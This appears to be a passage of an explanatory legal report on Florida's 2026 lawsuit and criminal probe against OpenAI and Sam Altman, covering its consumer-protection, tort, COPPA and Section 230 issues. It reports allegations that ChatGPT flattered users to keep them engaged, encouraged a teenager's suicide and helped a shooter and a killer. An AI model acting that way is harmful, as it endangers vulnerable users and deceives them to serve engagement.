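| Chatbots that seem human | Hourly reminders that the chatbot is not human | Limits on ChatGPT's use of first-person language |
| Penalties | Fines of $50,000, usually after 45 days to correct the violation | Up to $10,000 for each violation of FDUTPA |

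The lawsuit's penalty, as reported in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), could produce a much larger total than the bill's fines if a court counted each affected user as a separate violation.

The September request is stricter about children's use than the bill, which would have let minors use a companion chatbot with a parent's permission. But the bill would have applied to every company with such a product, while a court order would bind only OpenAI and its co-defendants. It is unclear whether ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, would have counted as a companion chatbot, though the complaint describes it in similar terms, as a tool that "feigns human compassion", according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

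One objection to the suit is that it would have a court set rules after the legislature declined to act. Legislators can hear from many companies and write exceptions, as they did for schools and theme parks, while a judge hears mainly from the two sides in one case. If Uthmeier won everything he asked for, the state's best-known chatbot would be subject to rules that one elected chamber had refused to consider.

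The state answers that it is enforcing existing law. In announcing the suit, the Florida Attorney General's Office relied on FDUTPA, which the legislature passed and under which it gave the attorney general power to seek injunctions. The House's refusal to take up a new bill did not repeal that law, and its members never voted on whether to exempt OpenAI.

This answer works well for the claim that OpenAI lied about ChatGPT's safety, since a state can sue over false advertising without an AI law. It is less convincing for detailed rules about how a chatbot talks. A ban on unfair practices does not mention first-person language, so the judge would have to decide whether restricting it was a suitable remedy for something OpenAI had done wrong.

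Uthmeier wants the legislature to go further. On 8 September he proposed criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products help people commit crimes, as FOX 35 Orlando reported in *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026). The proposal suggests he sees gaps in current criminal law. It would conflict with the White House's position that states should not punish developers for crimes committed by their users.

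### The split among Republicans

The most prominent Florida Republicans who support state authority over AI are DeSantis, Uthmeier and the bill's sponsors. Leek told a Senate committee, "If your plan is to wait for Congress, God help you," as Local 10 reported in *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House* (2026).

Republicans in other states have also resisted federal limits on state AI regulation. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, supported Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill but opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in her article *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia sponsored a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. The White House called it "unfixable", and the bill failed. Axios reported that fifty Republican state legislators then wrote to Trump to object to the pressure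 on Utah and other states.

Trump and Perez disagree, as does David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser when Trump signed the order. But Sacks wrote on X that preemption "would not apply to generally applicable state laws", such as those requiring online platforms to protect children from predators. That description fits the laws Uthmeier sued under, but not DeSantis's bill.

Some Republicans voted against the bill for other reasons. Senator Erin Grall, who opposed it both times, thought it was too weak. She argued that it would persuade parents the state was protecting their children when it wasn't (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*).

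The disagreement continued after Uthmeier sued. In June DeSantis attacked the White House because it might block state AI laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*. In September Trump posted that he was the only "guardrail" AI needed, but DeSantis still wanted controls (Turner, 2026, *Trump says he's the only 'guardrail' needed for AI data centers*).

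### The November 2026 elections

Republicans kept the offices of governor and attorney general on 3 November. Byron Donalds, a congressman endorsed by Trump, beat the Democrat David Jolly in the race for governor. Donalds led by 50.1 per cent to 48.7 when the Associated Press called the race (Cameron and Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*). He takes office on 5 January 2027. Uthmeier defeated José Javier Rodríguez, a Democrat and former state legislator, to win a four-year term as attorney general.

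Donalds agrees with DeSantis about who should regulate AI. On the day Uthmeier sued OpenAI, Donalds said he disagreed with Trump and wanted states to regulate the technology because Congress had been too slow on important issues. He said this even though Leading the Future, the committee that had endorsed Perez, planned to spend at least $5 million supporting Donalds's campaign, Atterbury and Leonard reported.

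Donalds's other main proposal on AI was federal and closer to Trump's position. Brown (2026), in *Florida GOP lawmaker and governor candidate says AI data center legislation keeps*, reported that he announced a bill in Congress in July that would make data centres get electricity and water privately instead of from public systems. Jolly wanted to pause construction of new data centres. It is unclear from Donalds's support for state authority which chatbot rules he would sign.

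When Uthmeier filed the suit, he said of OpenAI, "We're going to make them pay for hurting our kids." His re-election lets him continue the case and press the next legislature for the criminal penalties he proposed in September.

That legislature may be more receptive, because Perez is no longer Speaker. His successor, Sam Garrison, urged the House in his first speech, on 17 November, to treat AI as urgent after two years of deferring to Washington, as Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026) reported in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*. Garrison warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves faster than people could understand or control. He also created a committee on advanced technology and digital security, according to Focal News' *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026).

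The next regular session begins in March 2027, two months after DeSantis leaves office. If the legislature passes an AI bill then, Donalds will decide whether to sign it.

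## How Florida's lawsuit uses general law against OpenAI

All ten claims in Uthmeier's 83-page complaint rest on general law. The privacy group EPIC welcomed the suit for that reason, writing, "No law has an AI exemption."

Four of the ten claims allege violations of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA). The other six are negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of product liability, fraud and public nuisance. Each requires different proof, and the state's evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

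### What the state alleges

The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was neither. The office quotes OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Other advertisements showed families using ChatGPT to run a 2,000-acre farm and a tamale business. The state says none of the advertisements disclosed that ChatGPT can make mistakes or invent information.

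The state also accuses OpenAI of letting children use ChatGPT without their parents' knowledge. It alleges that the free version does not check users' ages and that a child can get a subscription by entering a false date of birth. OpenAI allegedly starts collecting personal data with the first message, before the user has opened an account or seen the terms of service. The company added parental controls in September 2025, but most work only if a family links the parent's account to the child's.

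Florida argues that ChatGPT is friendly for commercial reasons. The Miami Herald's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman* summarised the state's theory that a chatbot that agrees with users keeps them talking, which gives OpenAI more data and sells more subscriptions. As evidence, the state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. The Post used conversations that people had shared publicly, so they may not be typical.

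The most serious allegations concern deaths. Phoenix Ikner, whom prosecutors charged with the shooting at Florida State University, allegedly asked ChatGPT about notoriety, his gun and when the student union was busiest, and it answered. The state says ChatGPT also gave advice on concealing the killings of two University of South Florida students in 2026. It cites several suicides, including that of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him write a farewell note. These accounts come largely from news reports and other people's lawsuits, so the state will have to find its own evidence.

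Finally, the state alleges that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. According to the complaint, in 2024 the company moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day and cut months of testing to one week. OpenAI's preparedness team, which checks new models for catastrophic risks, later admitted that the process had been "squeezed".

### The consumer-protection claims

The Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) bans deceptive, unfair and unconscionable business practices, and the state makes a separate claim for each. In its fourth claim, the state treats violations of COPPA, the federal children's privacy statute, as unfair practices under Florida law.

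To prove deception, the state must show that OpenAI's statements or omissions were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment. It does not have to produce a customer who believed a particular advertisement.

This is probably the state's best claim, because the advertisements are public and a judge can compare them with OpenAI's technical documents. In 2023, for example, the company acknowledged that GPT-4 might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". OpenAI can answer that it published that warning itself, and that ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes. It can also dismiss the line about pocket experts as puffery, the legal term for boasts nobody takes literally, although a parent could reasonably take "safe by default" literally.

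The state also argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language is deceptive. That argument is weaker because most users know they are talking to software. The state replies that young users may not fully understand the difference between software and a person, and that some adults may believe the software is conscious.

The complaint cites two versions of the legal test for unfairness. Under the older one, a practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, oppressive or substantially harmful to consumers. Under the other, the practice must cause substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The state lists ten practices as unfair, including inadequate safety testing, missing age checks and features that encourage compulsive use.

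Under the second version, the state must address ChatGPT's benefits, which the complaint hardly discusses. Millions of Floridians use the product, presumably because they find it useful. The state has a better chance if it focuses on children, who are less able to avoid the harm, and on particular features that OpenAI could change without withdrawing ChatGPT.

The **unconscionability** claim uses a test that Florida courts developed for contracts. The test requires both a lack of meaningful choice and unreasonably one-sided terms, as when a car dealer rushes a buyer who can't read English into signing away the right to sue. The state says OpenAI offers its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, which is true of most software. To show one-sided terms, the state points to misleading safety claims and weak safeguards, but neither is a contract term. The claim therefore adds little to the first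 two.

**Children's data.** A violation of another law against unfair or deceptive practices also violates FDUTPA, and the state says COPPA is such a law. COPPA requires online services to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It applies to a service directed to children, or to one whose operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's data.

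Actual knowledge may be hard to prove. The state cites widespread reports of children using chatbots, including research in which 9 per cent of eight- and nine-year-olds did so. OpenAI can reply that knowing some users are children doesn't mean knowing that a particular user is one, especially if the child gave a false date of birth. It would help the state if internal records showed that OpenAI had identified accounts as belonging to young children and kept collecting their data.

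Federal policy still has some influence on these claims. Under FDUTPA, Florida courts must give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts have interpreted the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

FDUTPA also excludes claims for personal injury or death. The state can use it to seek penalties against OpenAI for telling parents that ChatGPT is safe, but needs a different kind of law to recover damages for a suicide or a shooting.

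### Negligence and product liability

To prove negligence, the state must show that OpenAI had a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that the failure caused harm. To prove gross negligence, the state must also show that the company knew of a clear and present danger and consciously disregarded it. The state relies on the same facts for both claims, mainly the shortened testing of GPT-4o and the warnings from OpenAI's researchers.

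The testing allegation has a gap because a longer review might not have revealed how GPT-4o would respond to a distressed teenager. OpenAI's preparedness team looks for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The state will need evidence that better testing would have found the danger and that OpenAI could have fixed it.

The two product claims use strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous product even if it was careful. If a new ladder collapses under a person of normal weight, for example, the injured buyer does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The state says that ChatGPT has a *defective design* because it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, because its risks outweigh its benefits, and because OpenAI could have built it more safely. The first argument may be enough on its own, because Florida's Supreme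 Court held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that a plaintiff need not prove that a safer design existed.

Florida's complaint is vague about what safer design OpenAI should have used. The state proposes a chatbot without the harmful features and says OpenAI should have listened to its scientists, which is about management rather than design. A jury could evaluate a more specific proposal, such as a chatbot that ends a conversation when a child asks about self-harm.

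For the *failure-to-warn* claim, Florida must prove that OpenAI did not adequately warn of risks it knew or should have known about. The claim fits some alleged harms better than others. A clear warning about emotional dependence might lead a parent to restrict a child's use, but a warning would hardly have stopped a man planning a shooting.

Both product claims also depend on whether a chatbot is a product. Courts have usually refused to treat information as one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia that contained errors. A federal appeals court rejected their product-liability claim, ruling that the ideas in a book are not a product.

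A more recent ruling supports Florida's case. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Orlando, Anne Conway, let most of her case proceed. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) explains that Conway accepted that the app could be a product and that the company owed users a duty of care. She decided only whether the claims were legally adequate, and the case settled before Garcia had to prove them. Her ruling does not bind the state judge in Highlands County.

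Conway allowed product claims based on defects in the app, but not those based on the ideas its characters expressed. Under that distinction, Florida could challenge missing age checks or features that prolong conversations more easily than a particular answer about drugs or guns.

### OpenAI's reply and the problem of causation

OpenAI responded to the suit by describing its safeguards. The ABA Journal reported in June 2026 that the company was adding more protections for minors, including tools to estimate users' ages and help parents monitor use. OpenAI also said it trains its models to be safe and decline some requests, according to eWeek's *Florida Sues OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns*. These measures may help the company show that it took reasonable care, but the state could use the newer ones to argue that safer designs had been available all along.

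OpenAI has given a fuller legal answer in a separate federal lawsuit by the widow of a man killed at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment, which the widow says does not protect its conduct.

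The same arguments would be strong against the state. A deliberate crime usually breaks the legal link between an earlier mistake and the victim's injury, unless the crime was foreseeable. A landlord who ignores a broken lock may be liable when an intruder attacks a tenant, because locks are meant to keep intruders out. The state needs to show that ChatGPT's conversations with Ikner contained comparable signs of danger, and that the attack would probably not have happened without ChatGPT's answers. Ikner might have found some of the same information with a search engine.

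Suicide raises a similar difficulty because courts have traditionally treated it as the person's independent act. These cases are stronger for the state than the shooting because ChatGPT allegedly encouraged the suicides rather than merely supplying facts. But Raine's parents sued in California, and several other incidents in the complaint took place in Texas, Maine, Nevada or British Columbia. These cases may show that OpenAI knew of a danger without proving any injury to a Floridian.

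The state also relies on OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". This is useful evidence that the company could make its chatbot too agreeable, but OpenAI was describing an update it released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew within days. Raine died two weeks before that update, and the shooting at Florida State University also came before it.

The evidence on wider harms, such as loneliness and mental decline, is weaker still:

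- Researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that people who used ChatGPT more each day over four weeks were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.
- Another MIT team recorded lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. The study had only 54 participants, and lower activity during an easier task does not establish lasting damage.
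- In a medical study, members of the public who consulted AI identified illnesses no more accurately than people who did not. That undermines advertising about health advice, but it does not suggest that the AI made their judgment worse.

Of the ten claims, the causation problem is greatest for negligence and product liability, where the state must connect OpenAI's conduct to actual injuries. To win a penalty for deceptive advertising, the state only has to show that the advertising was likely to mislead people and that OpenAI knew or should have known this.

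### Fraud and public nuisance

The fraudulent misrepresentation claim is against the OpenAI companies but not Altman, and it concerns only the safety of ChatGPT for teenagers. The state must prove that OpenAI made a false statement about an important fact, knew it was false and wanted people to act on it. It must also prove that people acted on the statement and suffered harm.

Fraud is much harder to prove than deception under FDUTPA. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but "should have known" describes carelessness rather than fraud. The complaint also doesn't identify a Florida family that relied on the slogan about teenagers. Florida's court rules require plaintiffs to describe a fraud in detail, so OpenAI may challenge the fraud claim early.

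Public nuisance is the broadest of the ten claims. It traditionally covers activities that interfere with the rights of a whole community, such as blocking a road or filling a neighbourhood with smoke. Florida statutes let the attorney general sue to stop a nuisance. The state says OpenAI has created one by harming public health and safety, citing the conduct described in the other nine claims. It wants a court order to end the harm and money to cover the costs.

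States have brought public nuisance claims over products before. Florida sued opioid makers, distributors and pharmacies partly for public nuisance, and Walgreens settled in 2022 for $683 million. Because the companies settled, the litigation did not establish how far nuisance law extends in Florida. Oklahoma took an opioid case to judgment and won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson, but the state's supreme court overturned the award in 2021, holding that nuisance law does not cover the manufacture and sale of a lawful product.

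A Florida gun case is an even closer warning for the state's lawsuit. Miami-Dade County sued gun makers for negligence, defective design and public nuisance, and asked a judge to order them to make guns safer. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a state appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. The court objected that the county was trying to use an injunction to regulate guns, which was the legislature's job.

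OpenAI could make the same objection to an order to redesign ChatGPT, although Uthmeier, unlike the county, has explicit statutory power to sue over nuisances and unfair practices.

### Altman's personal liability

A chief executive is liable for wrongs he personally commits, even while doing his job, but he is not automatically liable for the company's wrongs. If a restaurant owner orders staff to serve meat he knows is spoiled, a customer who falls ill can sue him as well as the restaurant.

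The Florida Attorney General's Office uses this theory in nine of the ten claims. It alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features to release, approved the deceptive conduct and profited from it. Its most specific allegation is that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. If a witness or an email confirmed that, the state would have evidence that he made the decision personally, not only that he held a senior position.

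Much of the other material about Altman is less useful. The complaint contains 31 paragraphs on his career, including disputes at two earlier companies and his brief removal by OpenAI's board in 2023. Many rely on an April 2026 New Yorker article that used some anonymous sources. Courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove that someone lied on one occasion by showing that he had lied on others. The episodes about safety reviews are more relevant. In one, Altman allegedly told the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them.

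The state must also show that the court has authority over Altman, who lives in California. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a woman attacked at a Florida 7-Eleven sued the chain's chief executive, who worked in Texas, over poor security. Florida's Supreme Court held that Florida courts could not hear a negligence claim against him based on decisions he had made for the company outside the state. The rule does not protect an executive accused of fraud or other intentional misconduct, which gives Uthmeier a reason to call Altman's conduct "reckless and willful".

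Garcia overcame a similar obstacle when she sued Character Technologies' founders. According to Rinkerman, Conway accepted jurisdiction over them because Garcia alleged that the company was their alter ego, meaning that they and the business were not really separate. Florida instead emphasises Altman's own decisions.

### What the state wants from the court

Uthmeier summarised his aims when he announced the suit. OpenAI should pay "by opening up their checkbook and changing the program", he said, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. The complaint asks for both:

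- *Court orders.* OpenAI would have to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, warn users about them and follow COPPA's rules on notice and parental consent for children under 13. It would also have to end the practices that violate FDUTPA or create a nuisance.
- *Civil penalties.* The state wants up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of FDUTPA. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.
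- *Damages and costs.* The state wants compensation, legal fees and the return of improper profits. It also asks for punitive damages, which are meant to punish, although a Florida plaintiff needs the judge's permission to pursue them.

In September, Uthmeier sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The complaint does not ask for any limit on developing new models.

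The complaint also does not give a total for the money Florida seeks. eWeek described the damages sought as billions of dollars, but the only amount in the complaint for the FDUTPA claims is "greater than" $50,000, the minimum for a case in a Florida circuit court. The penalties could range from trivial to enormous because the complaint does not define what counts as one violation.

The following table is a hypothetical example that assumes OpenAI wilfully collected data from 20,000 Florida children under 13 without their parents' consent. The state alleges only that there are "tens of thousands" of such users.

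| What the court counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's policy as a whole | 1 | $10,000 |
| Each child | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each conversation, at ten per child | 200,000 | $2 billion |

Counting each child makes sense because COPPA requires consent from each child's parent. An advertisement is harder to count because the court could count it once, or once for each person who saw it.

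A large number of violations would not guarantee a large penalty, because $10,000 is the maximum for each violation. In *United States v. Reader's Digest* (1981), the publisher mailed nearly 18 million imitation cheques and similar promotions in breach of an FTC order. A federal appeals court agreed that each mailing was a separate violation, but upheld a total penalty of $1.75 million, or about ten cents per mailing. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines also limits what a state can collect.

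### The criminal investigation

Uthmeier's first investigation of OpenAI covered the university shooting, teenage suicides and child sexual abuse material. ClickOrlando (2026) reported that it continued after he opened the criminal investigation in April 2026. Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution, part of his department, is conducting the criminal investigation.

Under Florida law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said if ChatGPT were a person, prosecutors would charge it with murder. Since they cannot charge software, he was considering whether OpenAI could be criminally liable, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

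Convicting OpenAI would be difficult. Someone who helps with a crime is normally guilty only if they intended it to happen. A company has no intentions apart from those of its people, and nobody has publicly identified an OpenAI employee who knew of Ikner's plan. Prosecutors would also have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas in the civil suit the state generally needs to show only that its account is more likely than not true.

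The subpoenas suggest that prosecutors want to find out what OpenAI's staff knew and who was responsible. The Florida Attorney General's Office demanded the company's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats to harm themselves or others and on reporting crimes to the police. It also demanded organisational charts and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT.

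An OpenAI spokeswoman, Kate Waters, called the shooting a tragedy but said the company was not responsible for it. She said OpenAI had shared information with the police on its own initiative, according to Fortune (2026).

The investigation was still open when Uthmeier filed the civil suit on 1 June. In *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, Rohrer (2026) referred to it on 29 September only as an inquiry into possible charges. News outlets had reported no charges by early December.

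### Why the complaint disclaims federal law

In paragraph 30 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office says it brings no federal claims and disclaims any that a reader might find implied elsewhere. It says it cites federal statutes only to show the public policy and standards behind its state claims.

The main purpose was presumably to keep the case in Florida state court. A company from another state can often move a lawsuit to federal court because the parties are citizens of different states. It cannot do so on that ground when the plaintiff is a state, because a state is not a citizen of any state. OpenAI therefore needed a federal issue in the complaint to move the case, and COPPA was the obvious one.

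Florida could have sued under COPPA directly, since Congress lets state attorneys general do so. But they have to sue in federal court, and they normally have to notify the FTC, which may then join the case. Uthmeier avoided both requirements by treating the alleged COPPA violations as unfair practices under FDUTPA. He repeated in the COPPA claim that he was not using his federal power.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court anyway, but Florida's strategy succeeded in September. According to Mealey's, the judge held that she had no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims that rest on a violation of federal law.

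Despite paragraph 30, OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that COPPA, Section 230 or the First Amendment defeats some of the claims.

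## Whether existing federal law blocks Florida's claims

OpenAI first used federal law to move the case to a different court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back in September 2026. The company's remaining federal defences are most likely to succeed against the claims about what ChatGPT told its users, and unlikely to succeed against the claim that OpenAI's own advertising was deceptive.

### OpenAI's move to federal court

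A defendant can remove a case from state to federal court by filing a notice, without either judge's permission. The state court must then pause the case until a federal judge decides which court should hear it. OpenAI filed its notice on 2 July, a month after Uthmeier sued, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

To move the case to federal court, OpenAI relied on Count IV, one of ten claims, which treats violations of COPPA as unfair practices under FDUTPA. A federal court can hear a claim that arises under federal law and can usually hear related state claims with it, so Count IV could have moved the whole case. OpenAI argued that Count IV arose under federal law despite Florida's disclaimer, and that applying COPPA to "artificial intelligence research services" was a novel question.

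On 10 July Florida asked Cannon to return the case to state court. Its lawyers called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the litigation, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). They also asked for the state's legal costs, WQCS reported. A federal judge can award those if the defendant had no objectively reasonable basis for moving the case to federal court.

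An earlier case had given Florida a reason to avoid federal court. Uthmeier's predecessor, Ashley Moody, sued Meta over children's privacy, and the case ended up before a federal judge in California along with hundreds of similar suits. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* reported that the judge refused Moody's request for a trial in Florida because COPPA generally requires a state to sue where the defendant is based. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so a claim under COPPA itself might have put Florida's case before a California jury.

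A state can also win large sums in its own courts. New Mexico kept a state-law case against Meta out of federal court and won a $375 million jury penalty. In August 2026, it won another $567 million to remedy a public nuisance, Tom's Hardware reported. Florida has also sought to litigate in state court, telling a federal appeals court in September 2025 that its dispute with Snap over teenagers' access to the company's app belonged there (Minsky, 2025, *Fla. Urges 11th Circ. To Remand Snap Inc. Suit To State Court*).

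### Cannon's ruling

Cannon, whom Trump appointed in 2020, had not ruled by 21 August, three weeks after the two sides finished filing their arguments. Mealey's reported her decision on 10 September. She concluded that she had no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims based on a violation of federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply.

The ruling on jurisdiction fits a long-standing rule. Plaintiffs choose which law to sue under, so a claim created by state law normally stays in state court even if the judge will have to interpret a federal statute along the way. The Supreme Court allows a narrow exception. Under *Gunn v. Minton* (2013), a state claim can go to federal court only if it meets four conditions:

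1. The claim necessarily raises a federal issue.
2. The two sides actually dispute that issue.
3. The issue is substantial, meaning that it matters to the federal system as a whole and not only to the parties.
4. A federal court could decide it without upsetting the balance that Congress struck between federal and state courts.

Cannon's conclusion means that Count IV failed at least one of these.

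OpenAI had a good argument on the first condition. Florida replied that COPPA was only one of several theories behind its consumer-protection claims, and a claim that can succeed without federal law does not necessarily raise a federal issue. That reply works for the FDUTPA claims about advertising or testing but is weaker for Count IV. The Florida Attorney General's complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026), bases that count almost entirely on COPPA. The only other support it gives is a sentence saying that Florida public policy also protects young children's data.

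The third condition was harder for OpenAI to meet. In *Grable & Sons v. Darue* (2005), a company whose land the federal tax agency had seized and sold argued that the agency had notified it in the wrong way. The Supreme Court let a federal court hear the case because the government needs to know that its tax sales are valid. By contrast, whether OpenAI knowingly collected data from children in Florida is mainly a question of fact about one company.

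The COPPA question was new, but that did not help OpenAI either. In *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), families from Canada and Scotland sued an American drug maker in an Ohio court, arguing that it had been negligent because it had broken a federal labelling law. The company replied that nobody had settled whether that law applied to sales abroad. The Supreme Court still sent the case back to the Ohio court, holding that the novelty of a federal issue does not determine which court hears the case.

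Each side could make an argument on the fourth condition. Congress let state attorneys general enforce COPPA in federal court, which suggests that it wanted federal judges to interpret the statute. But many state consumer laws borrow federal standards, and if every such claim could be removed, federal courts would take over a large part of state consumer protection.

OpenAI's position was weaker than Florida's, but a federal appeals court had accepted a similar argument in 2020. It came from pet-food makers whose customers had sued under Missouri law and relied on federal food and drug rules. The customers then deleted the references to federal law from their complaint, and in *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025) the Supreme Court held that the case therefore had to return to state court. Florida could have done the same by dropping Count IV, so a win for OpenAI might not have lasted.

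Complete preemption was an even weaker ground. In *Beneficial National Bank v. Anderson* (2003), the Supreme Court asked whether Congress had meant a federal statute to provide the only claim available on a subject. It had found that intent in just three areas: union contracts, employee benefits and interest charged by national banks. COPPA overrides only inconsistent state law, which leaves room for consistent state claims, so it can hardly provide the only claim available.

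### What the ruling leaves open

OpenAI almost certainly cannot appeal. Under federal law, an order returning a case to state court for lack of jurisdiction is "not reviewable on appeal or otherwise", even if the judge was wrong. Congress made exceptions for suits against federal officials and for certain civil-rights cases, but neither applies to OpenAI. The company could try again to move the case to federal court only if Florida changed its case, for example by adding a claim under COPPA itself.

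The ruling decides only which court hears the case, not whether federal law blocks any of the claims. A state judge will be the first to interpret the federal statutes, which gives Florida's courts more influence over AI companies than OpenAI wanted.

Either side could appeal to Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal and perhaps to the state's supreme court. The US Supreme Court could then review any federal question that decided the case.

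News outlets had reported no motion to dismiss in the state's case by early December. Digital Policy Alert lists none either, but its timeline omits the remand, so it may have missed other filings. The best guide to OpenAI's defences is what chatbot companies have argued in lawsuits by victims' families.

### COPPA's limit on state law

COPPA has a narrow express preemption clause. It bars states from imposing liability for online data practices if that liability is "inconsistent with the treatment of those activities or actions" under COPPA. The obvious dispute is whether a state law that forbids the same conduct as COPPA but sets its own penalties is inconsistent with it.

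The leading case is *Jones v. Google* (2023). Children, suing through their parents under the laws of several states, accused Google and the owners of popular YouTube channels of tracking them to target advertisements. A trial judge dismissed the case because COPPA already covered the subject. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision. It held that a state law is inconsistent with COPPA if it contradicts COPPA or obstructs its goals, but not if it requires the same thing. The judges also saw no reason why Congress would preserve state duties that match COPPA's but abolish the remedies for breaking them. The FTC, which enforces COPPA, had told the court it agreed.

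Under that reading, Count IV should survive. Florida wants OpenAI to follow the same rules on notice and parental consent that COPPA imposes. Florida's maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation is also well below the federal maximum of more than $50,000.

OpenAI has a better argument if Florida tries to go beyond COPPA. Suppose a ten-year-old enters a false date of birth and nobody at OpenAI notices. Unless ChatGPT is directed to children, OpenAI is not liable under COPPA, which requires actual knowledge that the user is a child. FDUTPA, however, penalises a company that "should have known" its conduct was unfair. A judge who applied the "should have known" standard here would be punishing OpenAI for something COPPA allows. Florida can avoid this conflict by first proving actual knowledge, then using "should have known" only to decide whether a penalty is due.

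The missing age checks raise a similar problem, because COPPA does not require a general-audience service to verify its users' ages. But in its main unfairness claim, Florida objects to the lack of checks because it lets children reach content about self-harm, eating disorders and mass murder. COPPA regulates data collection, so it has little bearing on what a child can read.

OpenAI could also object that Florida has avoided COPPA's limits on state enforcement. One limit bars a state from suing a company under COPPA while the FTC has a COPPA case pending against that company. Florida's best answer is that Congress applied those limits to suits under COPPA, not to suits under state consumer statutes.

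*Jones* does not bind a Florida judge, but another appeals court had already reached a compatible result. Viacom told parents on its Nickelodeon website that it did not collect any personal information about their children, and families later accused it of doing so. In *In re Nickelodeon* (2016), the Third Circuit held that COPPA did not block their privacy claim, because the alleged wrong was obtaining the data under false pretences. Florida could make the same argument against a company that advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers.

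Florida's own law, FDUTPA, also exempts conduct that federal law requires or specifically permits. OpenAI could therefore win part of the case without proving preemption if it found a COPPA rule that allowed what it did. COPPA lets a service collect a parent's contact details to ask for consent, for example, but that permission would cover very little of what Florida alleges.

### Section 230 and who wrote ChatGPT's answers

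Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Someone defamed in a letter printed by a newspaper can sue the newspaper, but someone defamed in a Facebook post generally has to sue the post's author instead of Facebook. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state law.

Florida's Supreme Court reads Section 230 broadly. In *Doe v. America Online* (2001), a mother accused the internet company of negligently failing to stop a man who had used its chat rooms to sell sexual images of her 11-year-old son. The court ruled 4–3 that Section 230 barred her claim. The decision binds the judge in Highlands County, so OpenAI would have a strong defence if ChatGPT's answers counted as other people's information.

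Section 230 probably doesn't block Florida's claims. It protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides, and it defines the provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing that information. People in a chat room write their own messages, whereas ChatGPT composes its replies. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute would not protect content that an AI system generates. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the two legislators who wrote Section 230, have taken the same view. These remarks aren't law, but they follow the text closely.

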